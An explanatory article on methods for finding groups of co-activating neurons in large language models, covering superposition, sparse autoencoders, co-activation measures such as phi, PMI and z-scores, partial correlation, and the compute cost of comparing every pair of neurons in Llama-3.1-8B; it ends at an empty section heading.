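# How to find groups of neurons that fire together in large neural networks

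## Neurons, features and what it means for them to fire together

A neural network computes with a large number of simple units, and only some of them are strongly active on any one input. Units that are repeatedly active on the same inputs may belong to one mechanism, such as the part of a language model that makes a plural verb follow a plural subject. The search for such groups is a branch of interpretability, the field that tries to explain how a trained network arrives at its outputs. Researchers can record the activity of every unit on any input and can switch any unit off, but the size of the networks makes the search difficult. Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta used in much of this work, has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, for a total of about 459,000 neurons and 105 billion pairs of neurons.

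The search for neurons that fire together began in neuroscience. In 1949, Donald Hebb proposed that brain cells which repeatedly fire together form "cell assemblies", and later researchers looked for these groups in recordings from many cells at once. *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) connects the older questions about neural coding to current work on artificial networks.

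### Neurons, the residual stream and the activation matrix

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP block (for "multilayer perceptron"), which works on one position at a time. Neither block replaces the vector it receives. Each adds its output to it, so that, in the notation of Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, the vector after layer *i* is

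*r*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ₋₁ + *a*ᵢ + *m*ᵢ

where *a*ᵢ is the output of the attention block and *m*ᵢ the output of the MLP block. This running sum is the residual stream.

The neurons sit inside the MLP block. The block multiplies its input *x* by a matrix, which gives several times more numbers than *x* has, passes these through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to get back to the size of the stream. Each number that comes out of the nonlinear step is the activation of one neuron. Most recent models use a gated version, in which a neuron has two sets of input weights, *g* and *u*, and the activation

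*h* = σ(*g*·*x*) × (*u*·*x*)

where σ is a function that stays near zero for clearly negative values and grows with positive ones. The neuron then adds *h* times a fixed vector of its own to the residual stream. Since the second factor can be negative, a gated neuron can be strongly active with either sign, and the two signs can mean different things. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, therefore count every neuron as two units, one for each sign.

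Some studies also use the word "neuron" for a single coordinate of the residual stream. "Residual-stream dimension" is a clearer name, because these coordinates differ from MLP neurons in a way that affects the results. The nonlinear function acts on each MLP neuron separately, which encourages features to align with individual neurons during training. The stream's coordinates have no comparable effect, because one could rotate the whole stream and adjust the weights to match without changing what the model computes. Researchers therefore call the MLP neurons a privileged basis.

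To see which units fire together, researchers run the model on *T* inputs and store the activations of *n* units in a matrix with *n* rows and *T* columns. The entry in row *i* and column *t* is the activation of unit *i* on input *t*. An input may be one token in its context, or a whole prompt of which only the last position counts. Take three imaginary neurons and five short prompts, with the activations at the last word:

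| | She peeled an | He closed the | It was an | They bought two | We walked to the |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 2.1 | 0.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Neuron B | 0.9 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Neuron C | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.5 |

Neurons A and B are both active on the two prompts that end in "an". A and C are also active together on exactly two prompts, so we can't distinguish the pairs by counting joint activations alone. We also need the count expected if the neurons fired independently. A and B each have a firing rate of 2/5, so the expected count is 5 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.8 joint activations, and the table has 2. C fires on every prompt, so the expected count for A and C is 5 × 0.4 × 1 = 2, the same as in the table. Only A and B co-activate in the sense used here, which is firing together more often than their separate firing rates predict. Five prompts are too few to trust this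 result. Two neurons that each fire on two of five prompts at random will fire on the same two one time in ten, and among 105 billion pairs even very unlikely coincidences are common.

### Why single neurons are often hard to read

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, which makes groups of them harder to interpret. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) describes findings by Dreyer and colleagues on ResNet50, an image classifier, in which one neuron responded strongly to lipstick and wild boars, and another to clock faces, combination locks and tall ground-walking birds. Language models also have polysemantic neurons. *NeuronScope* (2026) examines the texts that activate neuron 2941 in layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B and finds several well-separated clusters of meaning.

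One concept can also be spread over several neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski find that Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, uses three polysemantic neurons in layer 22 to translate the Russian word for "red", and they find no neuron devoted to red.

The best-known explanation is superposition, which Elhage and colleagues set out in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but for far more that are almost at right angles. A network can therefore represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction that runs across many neurons. This causes interference, since one active concept looks like slight activity of others. Interference is low when few concepts are present at a time, and small networks trained on such sparse data did arrange concepts this way. Under superposition, neurons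 that contribute to the same concept's direction will tend to fire together whenever that concept is present. The theory is weakest on co-activation, though, because most of it concerns concepts that occur independently of one another, as Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues point out in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026).

A polysemantic neuron does not prove superposition on its own. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, point out that concepts with perfectly separate directions also produce mixed neurons if those directions are rotated away from the neuron axes. Sometimes a neuron looks mixed because the words it responds to have several senses. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) applies standard scores to such words and finds that about 57% of the activating input pairs for neurons flagged as polysemantic share a word form.

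### Learned features

Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to get back from mixed neurons to single concepts. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, proposed them for language models in 2023 with polysemanticity as the stated motive. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that researchers train on the activations of the model under study. It turns an activation vector *x* into a longer vector

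*f* = *g*(*W*(*x* − *b*) + *c*)

where *W*, *b* and *c* are learned and *g* is a nonlinear function, and then rebuilds *x* as a weighted sum of learned directions, one for each entry of *f*. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and holds down the number of nonzero entries. The entries are the autoencoder's latents, and the hope is that each latent is a feature, a unit that fires on few inputs and carries one meaning.

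A transcoder has much the same form as an autoencoder, but it takes the input of an MLP block and is trained to produce the block's output. It therefore imitates what the block computes, whereas an autoencoder only describes existing activations. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) compares the two on a model built so that its MLP output is always a sum of a few known neuron vectors. The transcoder's final error was 3.8 times lower, and its vectors matched the true ones 52.6% better in average cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two directions agree. The MLP output of an ordinary model may not break down into so few vectors.

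In co-activation analysis, a latent is another row of the activation matrix, and it is convenient to work with because most of its entries are zero.

### Which unit is better?

Until recently, most researchers thought learned features were a better unit than neurons, and there is evidence for this. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 two-word phrases. For each phrase, they took the best-matching transcoder feature and the best-matching neuron and looked at the text that activated each most strongly. The feature fired on the phrase itself in 75.6% of cases, while the neuron almost never did. They also found that a neuron's strongest activations are about as easy to interpret as a transcoder feature's, but its weaker activations are clearly more mixed.

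Arora and colleagues questioned the common view by comparing circuits. A circuit is a small part of the network that produces a particular behaviour. They studied subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B: after "The parents", the model should give "are" a higher probability than "is". They gave each unit an attribution score, which estimates its effect on agreement, then kept the units with the highest scores and set all the others to their average activation. A circuit is faithful if it preserves agreement on its own, and complete if agreement disappears when the circuit is removed. They computed the scores from 300 sentence pairs for each of four templates and evaluated the circuits on 40 further pairs.

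Two changes made neuron circuits as sparse and as faithful as circuits built from autoencoder features. The first was to use activations inside the MLP block as the neuron baseline. Earlier comparisons had used the block's outputs, which are expressed in the coordinates of the residual stream and have no privileged basis. Switching to the inner activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller. The second was a better attribution method, RelP, which treats nonlinear steps as linear when it computes gradients and needs one backward pass instead of the older method's ten. With both changes, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness.

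This is a strong result on a narrow task, with four sentence templates and one grammatical contrast. A second experiment went somewhat beyond grammar by asking for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Arora and colleagues traced 257 high-scoring neurons and hand-picked 23 with informative descriptions, which fell into six groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capitals of other states instead. They also concede that a reasonably full circuit still has too many neurons for a person to read, and they call for principled ways to cluster them, for which co-activation is one candidate.

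Neurons and features also overlap more than the debate suggests. In 13 public transcoders, Shabalin and Piotrowski identified features whose input and output directions both closely match those of a single neuron. These features are a minority of each dictionary but account for over half of all feature activations in late layers. They also make up most of the features that reappear when the same transcoder is retrained from a different random start. Such neuron-like features are rare in early layers. Two late-layer features that fire together strongly may therefore often correspond to two neurons, while in early layers the choice between neurons and features probably changes what a search can find.

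In an October 2026 essay, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, estimated that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in the model Qwen3-32B have one main job. The estimate is quoted in *I Can See Everything*, a review of the ensuing debate. He calls the audit behind it preliminary, and the figure depends heavily on how broadly a job is defined. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubts that a partial account of a neuron can ever guarantee a complete picture, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. His example is a neuron that looks harmless alone but does something quite different in combination with another. If he is right, even neurons with one main job have to be studied in groups.

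### Four reasons why two units fire together

The simplest reason two neurons fire together is that something in the input activates both. Neurons A and B in the table could both respond to the word "an" and have no further connection. Neurons in the same MLP block compute in parallel, so they cannot affect each other at the same token position. When two of them fire together there, a common input is always part of the reason.

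One unit may also drive the other. A neuron in an early layer adds its vector to the residual stream, and if that vector points along the input weights of a neuron in a later layer, the later neuron becomes more active. In the steps from Dallas to Texas to Austin, for example, the neurons for the state depend on those for the city.

A third possibility is redundancy, where several units do the same job. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, describe six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that promote words beginning with a vowel after "an". They switched off the other MLP neurons in the six layers containing these neurons, except for four that rank among the most influential on more than a fifth of all prompts. They then removed members of the group and measured the change in the model's next-word probabilities.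 Removing all six neurons produced an average KL divergence of 4.56, while removing any one produced 0.06 to 0.07, a pattern they call redundant voting.

Finally, units may jointly produce an output that none of them could produce alone. Feucht and colleagues traced addition in Llama-3.1-8B to 28 neurons in layer 18, whose activations rise and fall periodically with the numbers involved. A neuron whose activation repeats every ten numbers can help determine the last digit of a sum, but not the tens digit. Shabalin and Piotrowski found transcoder features that match these neurons, and removing the features' contributions reduced accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%.

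All four reasons can produce the same pattern in the activation matrix, and several may hold for one pair at once. A joint count is symmetric, so it cannot show which of two units drives the other. It also cannot show whether the output depends on both. To find out, researchers have to intervene, usually by ablation, which means setting chosen units to zero or to an average value and observing what changes.

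Researchers first choose the units and inputs and record the activations. They then score pairs of units by how far their joint activity exceeds chance. A large model has too many pairs to score and store easily, so they reduce the search, for instance by sampling or by counting only the pairs that actually fire together. They turn the strong pairs into groups, usually by treating units as nodes of a graph and looking for densely connected regions. Finally, they test on fresh inputs whether each group is real and intervene on it to learn what it does.

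## Choosing the recordings and the measure of co-activation

Before comparing units, researchers have to decide which units to record, at which token positions, on what text, and which number to store for each unit. These decisions can make unrelated units look linked or hide a real link. The measure of co-activation matters just as much, because common measures can rank the same two pairs of units in opposite order.

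### Units, positions and text

Researchers can only find links between units they have recorded. A recording of one layer misses groups that span several layers, such as the six neurons in six layers that promote words starting with a vowel after "an". A recording of MLP neurons alone leaves out the attention blocks, even when two neurons fire together because of information that attention moved.

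Recording every token produces many columns for the activation matrix with the least computation, since one pass through a document of 1,000 tokens gives 1,000 columns. But neighbouring tokens share most of their context, so a million consecutive tokens provide less independent evidence than a million separate prompts. Shilov and colleagues record only the last token of each prompt, where the model is about to predict the next one. Each column then corresponds to a single prediction, but this method misses mechanisms spread over several positions. Their example is "2+5=", where some neurons may process the numbers at earlier positions while others do the addition at the end.

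Recording every token doesn't solve this problem, because neurons that fire at different positions never share a column. A wider window can help. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) counted two autoencoder features as firing together if both fired anywhere in the same block of 256 tokens. They used Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, and an autoencoder with about 16,000 features. On average, 41 of these are active at each token, so the average feature is active on about one token in 400. If its firings were random, it would appear in nearly half of all blocks. Real features tend to fire in bursts, so the true share is probably lower, but a wide window still makes rare units look common. It also links features that are related only through the document's topic.

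Some tokens deserve special treatment, such as the marker at the start of a text. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, studied OPT, a family of language models from Meta, and found that this marker accounts for most of the activations of many neurons. They left it out when they searched for neurons that detect particular words. They also found neurons that respond to a token's position regardless of the text. In the second layer of the smallest model, ten such neurons together cover all the positions in the input, each responding to some of them. Two neurons that are active over the same range of positions will co-activate on any text.

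Less obviously, the mix of text changes how strongly two units appear to be linked. Imagine two units that fire independently of each other on 10% of the tokens in computer code and never fire in prose. If half the text is code, each unit fires on 5% of all tokens and the two fire together on 0.5%, twice the 0.25% expected if they fired independently across all the text. If only a tenth of the text is code, they fire together ten times as often as expected. The link reflects a real shared response to code, but it disappears when we score code and prose separately. In the data of Li and colleagues, every co-occurrence measure they tried produced a cluster of features for code and mathematics.

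A mix can also contain too few prompts of a particular kind. Shilov and colleagues drew half their prompts from educational web pages, a quarter from Wikipedia and a quarter from mathematical pages, then added about half a million aimed at particular behaviours, including grammar in four other languages, program code and quiz answers. They still found that the groups were sensitive to the data, and they warn that a mechanism can go unnoticed because too few prompts activate it.

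### Activation size or effect on the output

A neuron's activation shows how strongly it responds to the input, but a strong response need not affect the output. The neuron may add a vector to the residual stream that makes no difference to the next word. Shilov and colleagues therefore store an attribution score, which for a neuron with activation *h* is

| *h* × ∂ log *p*(*ŷ*) / ∂*h* |

where *p*(*ŷ*) is the probability the model gives to its own most likely next token. The derivative is the rate at which the log-probability changes with the activation. Multiplied by *h*, it approximates the change that would follow from setting the neuron to zero. In their own comparison, groups built from attribution scores accounted for more than three times as many predictions as groups built from activation size.

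Attribution loses other information. Because the score uses an absolute value, a neuron that raises the probability of the predicted word and one that lowers it can seem to belong to the same group. The score is also a linear estimate from the current activation, so it can be badly wrong where the output responds nonlinearly. A neuron that responds to every mention of Texas will score highly only where Texas matters for the next word. If the aim is to learn what a group of neurons detects, activation size may be the better measure.

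### When a unit counts as active

Researchers can keep the raw numbers or reduce each one to "on" or "off". On/off data take less space and allow simple counting, but they need a rule for what counts as on. The rule is simple for the OPT models: a neuron is on when its value is above zero, because their nonlinear function (ReLU) turns every negative value into exactly zero. GPT-2 uses a smoother function, GeLU, which can output small negative values. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) measured how often each GPT-2 neuron rises above zero.

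Their results suggest that this threshold is arbitrary for most neurons. They recorded the value that enters the nonlinear function, and for the typical neuron it roughly follows a bell curve, with no gap between on and off. If the curve is centred on zero, the neuron is active on half of tokens with a threshold of zero, but on only 2.3% with a threshold two standard deviations higher. A small minority of neurons have a natural threshold, because they stay negative on most tokens and occasionally jump to a high positive value.

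A threshold also weakens the measured correlations. If two units have normally distributed activations with a correlation of 0.5, and we mark each unit as "on" when it is above its average, the correlation between the on/off values is only 0.33. A higher threshold lowers it further, but it keeps the strongest activations, which are the easiest to interpret. Li and colleagues counted only values above 1 for autoencoder latents, even though these latents are often exactly zero and so seem to need no threshold.

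Ranking neurons by score avoids the need for a fixed threshold. Shilov and colleagues treat the five neurons with the highest attribution scores in each layer as active on that prompt. With 14,336 neurons in a layer, the average neuron is counted as active on about one prompt in 2,900. This works even when all the scores on a prompt are small, but every layer gets exactly five active neurons, even if it contributes nothing to the prediction or has twenty relevant neurons. The limit also means that selecting one neuron leaves fewer places for others in its layer, which slightly lowers their joint counts.

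### Dead and dense units

A neuron that never fires in a recording has no measurable co-activation with other neurons. Voita and colleagues ran OPT models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters on more than 20 million tokens. In some layers of the largest model, over 70% of neurons never fired. They found these "dead" neurons only in the first half of the network. They point out that a dead neuron may respond to a pattern so rare that their text didn't contain it. Even if the tokens were independent, never firing on 20 million of them would only rule out firing rates above roughly one in 7 million. The OPT percentages don't carry over to newer models with gated neurons, where an activation is rarely exactly zero.

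A dead unit's activation is constant, so its correlation with any other unit is zero divided by zero. The clustering code in NeuroX, a library for analysing neurons, replaces this undefined result with 0. A dead unit then looks the same as a working unit that is unrelated to all the others, so it makes sense to remove constant units before computing correlations.

Dense units are active on so many inputs that they appear to fire together with every other unit. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied autoencoder latents that fire on 10% to 50% of tokens, using 10% as the threshold for "dense". To test whether these latents were a by-product of training the autoencoder, they removed the directions the latents spanned from the activations of Gemma 2 2B and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. It learned almost no dense latents. When they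 instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents, dense latents appeared again. The density therefore seems to come from the model itself. Some dense latents track the position in a sentence or paragraph, some promote words with a particular first letter, and some affect the model's confidence in its next-word prediction. Fewer than half have an explanation so far.

This makes it hard to decide what to do with dense units. Keeping them may connect unrelated groups, but dropping them removes parts of the model that contribute to its computation. Shilov and colleagues compromise by removing "always on" neurons from the finished groups but leaving them active when testing whether a group is sufficient for a prediction. They label a neuron "always on" if it is among the top five of its layer on more than 20% of prompts, a criterion that 17 neurons meet.

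Many dense latents also come in pairs whose members point in nearly opposite directions and together describe one line. The two can rarely be active at the same time, so a count of joint firings would place them far apart.

### Measures for raw activations

Write *x*ₜ and *y*ₜ for the activations of two units on input *t*, and *x̄* and *ȳ* for their averages over *T* inputs. The covariance is

cov(*x*, *y*) = (1/*T*) Σₜ (*x*ₜ − *x̄*)(*y*ₜ − *ȳ*)

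The covariance of two units is positive if they tend to be above their averages on the same inputs. Its size depends on the scale of the activations, which is partly arbitrary. For example, doubling the input weights *u* of a gated neuron and halving its output vector doesn't change what the model computes, but it doubles the neuron's covariance with every other neuron.

Pearson correlation removes the scale by dividing by the spread of both units:

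*r* = cov(*x*, *y*) / √(var(*x*) × var(*y*))

Correlation runs from −1 to 1. Gurnee and colleagues used it to look for the same neuron in different models. They recorded neuron activations on 100 million tokens in five GPT-2 models trained from different random starts, then matched each neuron in one model to its most correlated neuron in each of the others. The highest of many thousands of correlations will be above zero even if no true match exists, so they repeated the search with random mixtures of the other model's neurons and subtracted the highest correlation from that search. In the medium-sized model, only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons exceeded this baseline by more than 0.5. A follow-up, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), uses the same measure and threshold but only 5 million tokens.

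A few extreme values can dominate a Pearson correlation. For example, if two neurons both jump to 30 on the first token of every 1,000-token document, but are uncorrelated on all other tokens, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, their correlation over all tokens is 0.47. This is a good reason to leave out start markers.

Researchers also need to decide whether to ignore the sign of a correlation. Two neurons whose activations always move in opposite directions may carry the same information, and NeuroX by default groups neurons by the absolute value of their correlation.

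Cosine similarity looks much like Pearson correlation but does not subtract the averages:

cos(*x*, *y*) = Σₜ *x*ₜ*y*ₜ / √(Σₜ *x*ₜ² × Σₜ *y*ₜ²)

The two measures nearly agree for units that are usually at zero, because their averages are small, but they can differ completely for units that are always on. Two independent neurons that both hover around 10 with a standard deviation of 1 have a Pearson correlation of zero and a cosine similarity of 0.99. Many studies also report the cosine similarity between two features' weight vectors, which compares the features' directions and doesn't measure when they fire.

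### Measures for on/off data

With on/off data, four numbers are enough to describe a pair of units: the number of inputs *T*, the counts *c*₁ and *c*₂ of inputs on which each unit is active, and the co-occurrence count *c*₁₂ of inputs on which both are active. If the units fired independently, we would expect *c*₁₂ to be *c*₁*c*₂/*T*.

Jaccard similarity is the share of inputs with both units active among the inputs with at least one active:

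*J* = *c*₁₂ / (*c*₁ + *c*₂ − *c*₁₂)

The Dice coefficient, 2*c*₁₂/(*c*₁ + *c*₂), always ranks pairs in the same order as Jaccard. The overlap coefficient divides *c*₁₂ by the smaller of the two counts, so it reaches 1 whenever one unit fires only on inputs where the other also fires. The simple matching coefficient also counts inputs where neither unit fires, so it is nearly useless for sparse units. Any two units that rarely fire will match on almost every input.

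Conditional probability has a direction:

*P*(2 | 1) = *c*₁₂ / *c*₁  and  *P*(1 | 2) = *c*₁₂ / *c*₂

Suppose a unit for Texas fires on 1,000 tokens, and a unit for American places fires on 100,000 tokens, including all of those 1,000. The probability that the American places unit fires when the Texas unit does is 1, while the probability of the reverse is 0.01. Such a gap can show that one unit is a special case of another, but not which unit drives which, because the gap comes entirely from the difference in firing rates. The Jaccard similarity for this pair is only 0.01, so a search that relied on it would miss the connection.

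The phi coefficient is the Pearson correlation of the on/off values. In terms of counts, it is

φ = (*T* × *c*₁₂ − *c*₁*c*₂) / √(*c*₁(*T* − *c*₁) × *c*₂(*T* − *c*₂))

It is zero for independent units. It can reach 1 only if both units fire equally often, which is why the Texas pair scores just 0.09 when *T* is a million.

Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, compares the actual count with the expected one as a ratio:

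PMI = log₂(*T* × *c*₁₂ / (*c*₁*c*₂))

Each bit of PMI represents a doubling, so a PMI of 3 bits means that two units fire together eight times as often as they would if they fired independently.

The *z*-score also starts from the expected count but measures the difference in standard deviations:

*z* = (*c*₁₂ − *c*₁*c*₂/*T*) / √(*c*₁*c*₂(*T* − *c*₁)(*T* − *c*₂)/*T*³)

The denominator is the standard deviation the joint count would have if each unit fired the same number of times but on random inputs. Shilov and colleagues use a *z*-score for the links in their graph because raw counts overstate the links between neurons that fire frequently, which often fire together without any specific relationship.

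### Two pairs over a million tokens

An example with 1,000,000 tokens shows how much the choice of measure matters. The units in pair A fire 10,000 and 20,000 times and are active together on 1,000 tokens, five times the expected 200. The units in pair B each fire 500,000 times and are active together on 260,000 tokens, only 4% more than the expected 250,000.

| Measure | Pair A | Pair B | Question it helps with |
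|---|---|---|---|
| Co-occurrence count | 1,000 | 260,000 | On how many inputs are both active? |
| Covariance of on/off values | 0.0008 | 0.01 | How large is the excess as a share of all inputs? |
| Cosine similarity | 0.071 | 0.52 | How similar are the two rows of the matrix, with no allowance for chance? |
| Jaccard similarity | 0.034 | 0.35 | How much of their combined activity do they share? |
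| *P*(2 given 1) | 0.10 | 0.52 | If the first is active, how likely is the second? |
| *P*(1 given 2) | 0.05 | 0.52 | If the second is active, how likely is the first? |
| Phi | 0.057 | 0.040 | How strongly do they vary together? |
| PMI | 2.3 bits | 0.06 bits | How many times more often than expected do they fire together? |
| *z*-score | 57 | 40 | How hard is it to explain the excess by chance? |

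Pair B comes first on the count, covariance, cosine similarity, Jaccard similarity and both conditional probabilities. Pair A comes first on phi, PMI and the *z*-score. Pair B's lead on Jaccard similarity is almost entirely due to its high firing rates. Two independent units that each fire half the time would have a Jaccard similarity of 0.33, and pair B has 0.35. Independent units with pair A's firing rates would have 0.007, a fifth of pair A's actual value.

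Covariance subtracts the expected count, but it is still higher for pair B, which exceeds its expected count by 10,000 tokens, compared with 800 for pair A. Phi divides this excess by how much units with those firing rates can vary, which is much greater for units that are on half the time.

The *z*-score and phi are closely related. The formulas above give

*z* = φ × √*T*

and here √*T* is 1,000, so 0.057 becomes 57 and 0.040 becomes 40. Within one recording, *T* is the same for every pair, so the two measures produce the same ranking. They differ when the recording grows. With ten million tokens and the same firing rates, phi would stay where it is while the *z*-scores would rise to 182 and 126. Phi describes the strength of a link, and the *z*-score describes the evidence that there is one. Given enough text, a negligible link will pass any fixed *z* threshold. The score also treats tokens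 as independent, so for neighbouring tokens from the same documents it tends to overstate the evidence.

Some analysts use the square root of the expected count as a quick estimate of the standard deviation. This barely changes the *z*-score for pair A, but it gives pair B a *z*-score of 20 instead of 40, because the estimate only works for units that rarely fire.

PMI separates the two pairs much more sharply than phi does, which helps in finding specific partnerships between rare units. A unit that fires half the time can never have a PMI above 1 bit with anything, so dense units drop to the bottom of the list. The drawback is that very rare units can score highly by coincidence. If two units each fire once in a million tokens, on the same token, their PMI is almost 20 bits. Their phi and Jaccard similarity are both 1, and their *z*-score is 1,000. These are the highest possible scores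 on all four measures, and a large model has enough pairs for many such coincidences. Shilov and colleagues require a minimum joint count as well as a minimum *z*-score, for this or a similar reason, and any search that includes rare units needs a similar rule.

### Removing indirect links

All of these measures compare two units at a time, so they can't distinguish a direct link from an indirect one. *Topology Identification and Inference over Graphs* (Mateos, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two genes whose activity is highly correlated only because a third gene regulates both. In a language model, two neurons in later layers might be correlated only because a neuron for Texas influences both.

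Partial correlation is an attempt to remove such links. It is the correlation that remains between two units after we use linear regression to account for all the others. For three units with correlations *r*₁₂, *r*₁₃ and *r*₂₃, the partial correlation of units 1 and 2 is

(*r*₁₂ − *r*₁₃*r*₂₃) / √((1 − *r*₁₃²)(1 − *r*₂₃²))

If units 1 and 2 each have a correlation of 0.8 with unit 3 and a correlation of 0.64 with each other, the numerator is 0.64 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0, so unit 3 accounts for all of the correlation between units 1 and 2.

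For many units, one collects all the covariances in a matrix Σ and computes its inverse Θ, the precision matrix. The partial correlation of units *i* and *j* is then

−θᵢⱼ / √(θᵢᵢθⱼⱼ)

where θᵢⱼ is the entry of Θ in row *i* and column *j*. If the data follow a joint bell curve, a zero in this matrix means that two units are independent once we know the values of all the others. A covariance, by contrast, mixes direct and indirect dependence, as *Joint Precision Neural Networks* (2026) points out.

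The method only works if Σ has an inverse. *Non-asymptotic Estimation of Sparse Partial Correlation via Joint Partial Regression* (2025) links partial correlation to regression, which shows why. If we predict each unit as well as possible from all the others, the partial correlation of two units is the correlation between their prediction errors with the sign reversed. If the other units predict one unit perfectly, there is no error to correlate, and Σ has no inverse. This happens when a unit is dead or two units are identical. It also happens when there are fewer inputs than units, because a perfect prediction then always exists. For the 459,000 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B, we would need more than 459,000 inputs for an inverse to exist, and many more for a stable one. Ten million prompts provide about 22 inputs per neuron.

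When data are scarce, statisticians often use the graphical lasso, which chooses Θ to make the data as likely as possible while penalizing large entries in Θ. The penalty pushes many entries to exactly zero. According to Mateos and colleagues, efficient versions can handle thousands of units in a few minutes. That is enough for a small selection of neurons but far too few for a whole model.

Even with unlimited data, partial correlation may be a poor fit for this search. Because it accounts for all other units, it weakens the links within redundant groups, such as the six neurons for "an", which are among the things researchers hope to find. Suppose the units in a group all do the same job and every pair has a correlation of 0.5. The partial correlation between any two is 0.1 in a group of ten and 0.01 in a group of a hundred. Each unit's behaviour is already largely predictable from the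 rest of the group, so adding any single unit improves the prediction very little.

Sparse activations also look nothing like a bell curve. For on/off data, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, use the Ising model from physics. Each unit *i* has a state *s*ᵢ, which is +1 if it is active and −1 if it is not, and the probability of a whole pattern of states is proportional to

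exp(Σ *J*ᵢⱼ*s*ᵢ*s*ⱼ + Σ *h*ᵢ*s*ᵢ)

The first sum runs over all pairs and the second over all units. *h*ᵢ accounts for how often unit *i* fires, and the coupling *J*ᵢⱼ is the direct link between units *i* and *j* given all the others. A unit that fires everywhere gets a large *h*ᵢ and weak couplings, so it no longer seems linked to every other unit. Strongly negative couplings can also be informative. For example, features for different days of the week may rarely be active together, even though they belong to one concept.

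### Comparisons on real features

Li and colleagues compared five co-occurrence measures: simple matching, Jaccard, Dice, overlap and phi. They used each one to divide an autoencoder's features into groups, then checked how well the groups agreed with the directions in which the features point. The groups made with phi agreed best. In one test, the agreement was 954 standard deviations above the level for shuffled labels. With thousands of features, even loose agreement can produce a number that large, so the result rules out chance but doesn't show that the match is close.

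Bhalla and colleagues question whether measures of co-activation should be judged by their agreement with the features' directions. They chose three concepts in Llama-3.1-8B (colours, days and temperature), took the three features that best represent each, and computed the similarity of all nine with five measures. Ising couplings and conditional probability separated the concepts most clearly. Pearson correlation of the raw activations and cosine similarity of the features' directions both failed to separate them. They suggest that features for one concept need not point in similar directions, because each may cover a different part of it. If that holds generally, Li and colleagues' result is weak evidence for phi, since it rests on agreement with those directions. However, nine features are too few to establish this, and the comparison did not include phi or the *z*-score.

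## What comparing every pair costs, and how far exact computation reaches

Most of the measures above need only a few sums for each pair of units. For on/off data, the co-occurrence count *c*₁₂ is the sum of the products *x*ₜ*y*ₜ over all inputs, because the product is 1 when both units are active and 0 otherwise. For raw activations, the same sum gives the covariance, correlation and cosine similarity once we know each unit's own totals. If *X* is the activation matrix, with *n* rows for the units and *T* columns for the inputs, the matrix product

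*S* = *XX*ᵀ

contains this sum for every pair. An exhaustive comparison is therefore one large matrix multiplication, followed by a short calculation for each entry of *S*.

### How the costs grow

A set of *n* neurons has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. One layer of Llama-3.1-8B has about 103 million pairs, and a table with 4 bytes per pair takes 0.41 GB. The whole model has 32 times as many neurons but about 1,000 times as many pairs, so its table takes 421 GB.

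Each entry of *S* takes *T* multiplications and *T* additions, so all *n*² entries take 2*n*²*T* operations. The figures below are for ten million tokens and a GPU (the type of chip that runs most language models) that sustains 100 trillion operations per second, a realistic rate for a data-centre GPU working with 2-byte numbers.

| What we compare | Units | Pairs | Size of the table | Operations | Time on one GPU |
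|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 14,336 | 103 million | 0.41 GB | 4.1 × 10¹⁵ | 41 seconds |
| All 32 layers, each on its own | 14,336 per layer | 3.3 billion | 13 GB | 1.3 × 10¹⁷ | 22 minutes |
| The whole model | 458,752 | 105 billion | 421 GB | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ | 12 hours |
| A million features | 1,000,000 | 500 billion | 2 TB | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 56 hours |

*S* is symmetric, so computing only half of it roughly halves the values in the last two columns. Even without this saving, most research groups could run the multiplication for the whole model.

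Running a model with 8 billion parameters takes about 16 billion operations per token, since each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Comparing all pairs of neurons takes 421 billion operations per token, or 26 times as many, while comparing pairs only within each layer takes 13 billion. If we record only the last token of each prompt, as Shilov and colleagues do, a prompt of 100 tokens takes 1.6 trillion operations to process and produces a single column, so comparing all pairs adds only about a quarter more operations.

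Comparing every triple is much harder, because the number of triples grows with the cube of *n*. The neurons of one layer form 491 billion triples, more than four times the number of pairs in the whole model. The whole model has 1.6 × 10¹⁶ triples, and a table of them would take 64 petabytes. Researchers therefore build larger groups from pair scores, but pair scores can miss some relationships. Suppose units A and B each fire half the time, independently of each other, and unit C fires whenever exactly one of them does. Any two of the three look independent, although together they determine the third.

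### What runs out first

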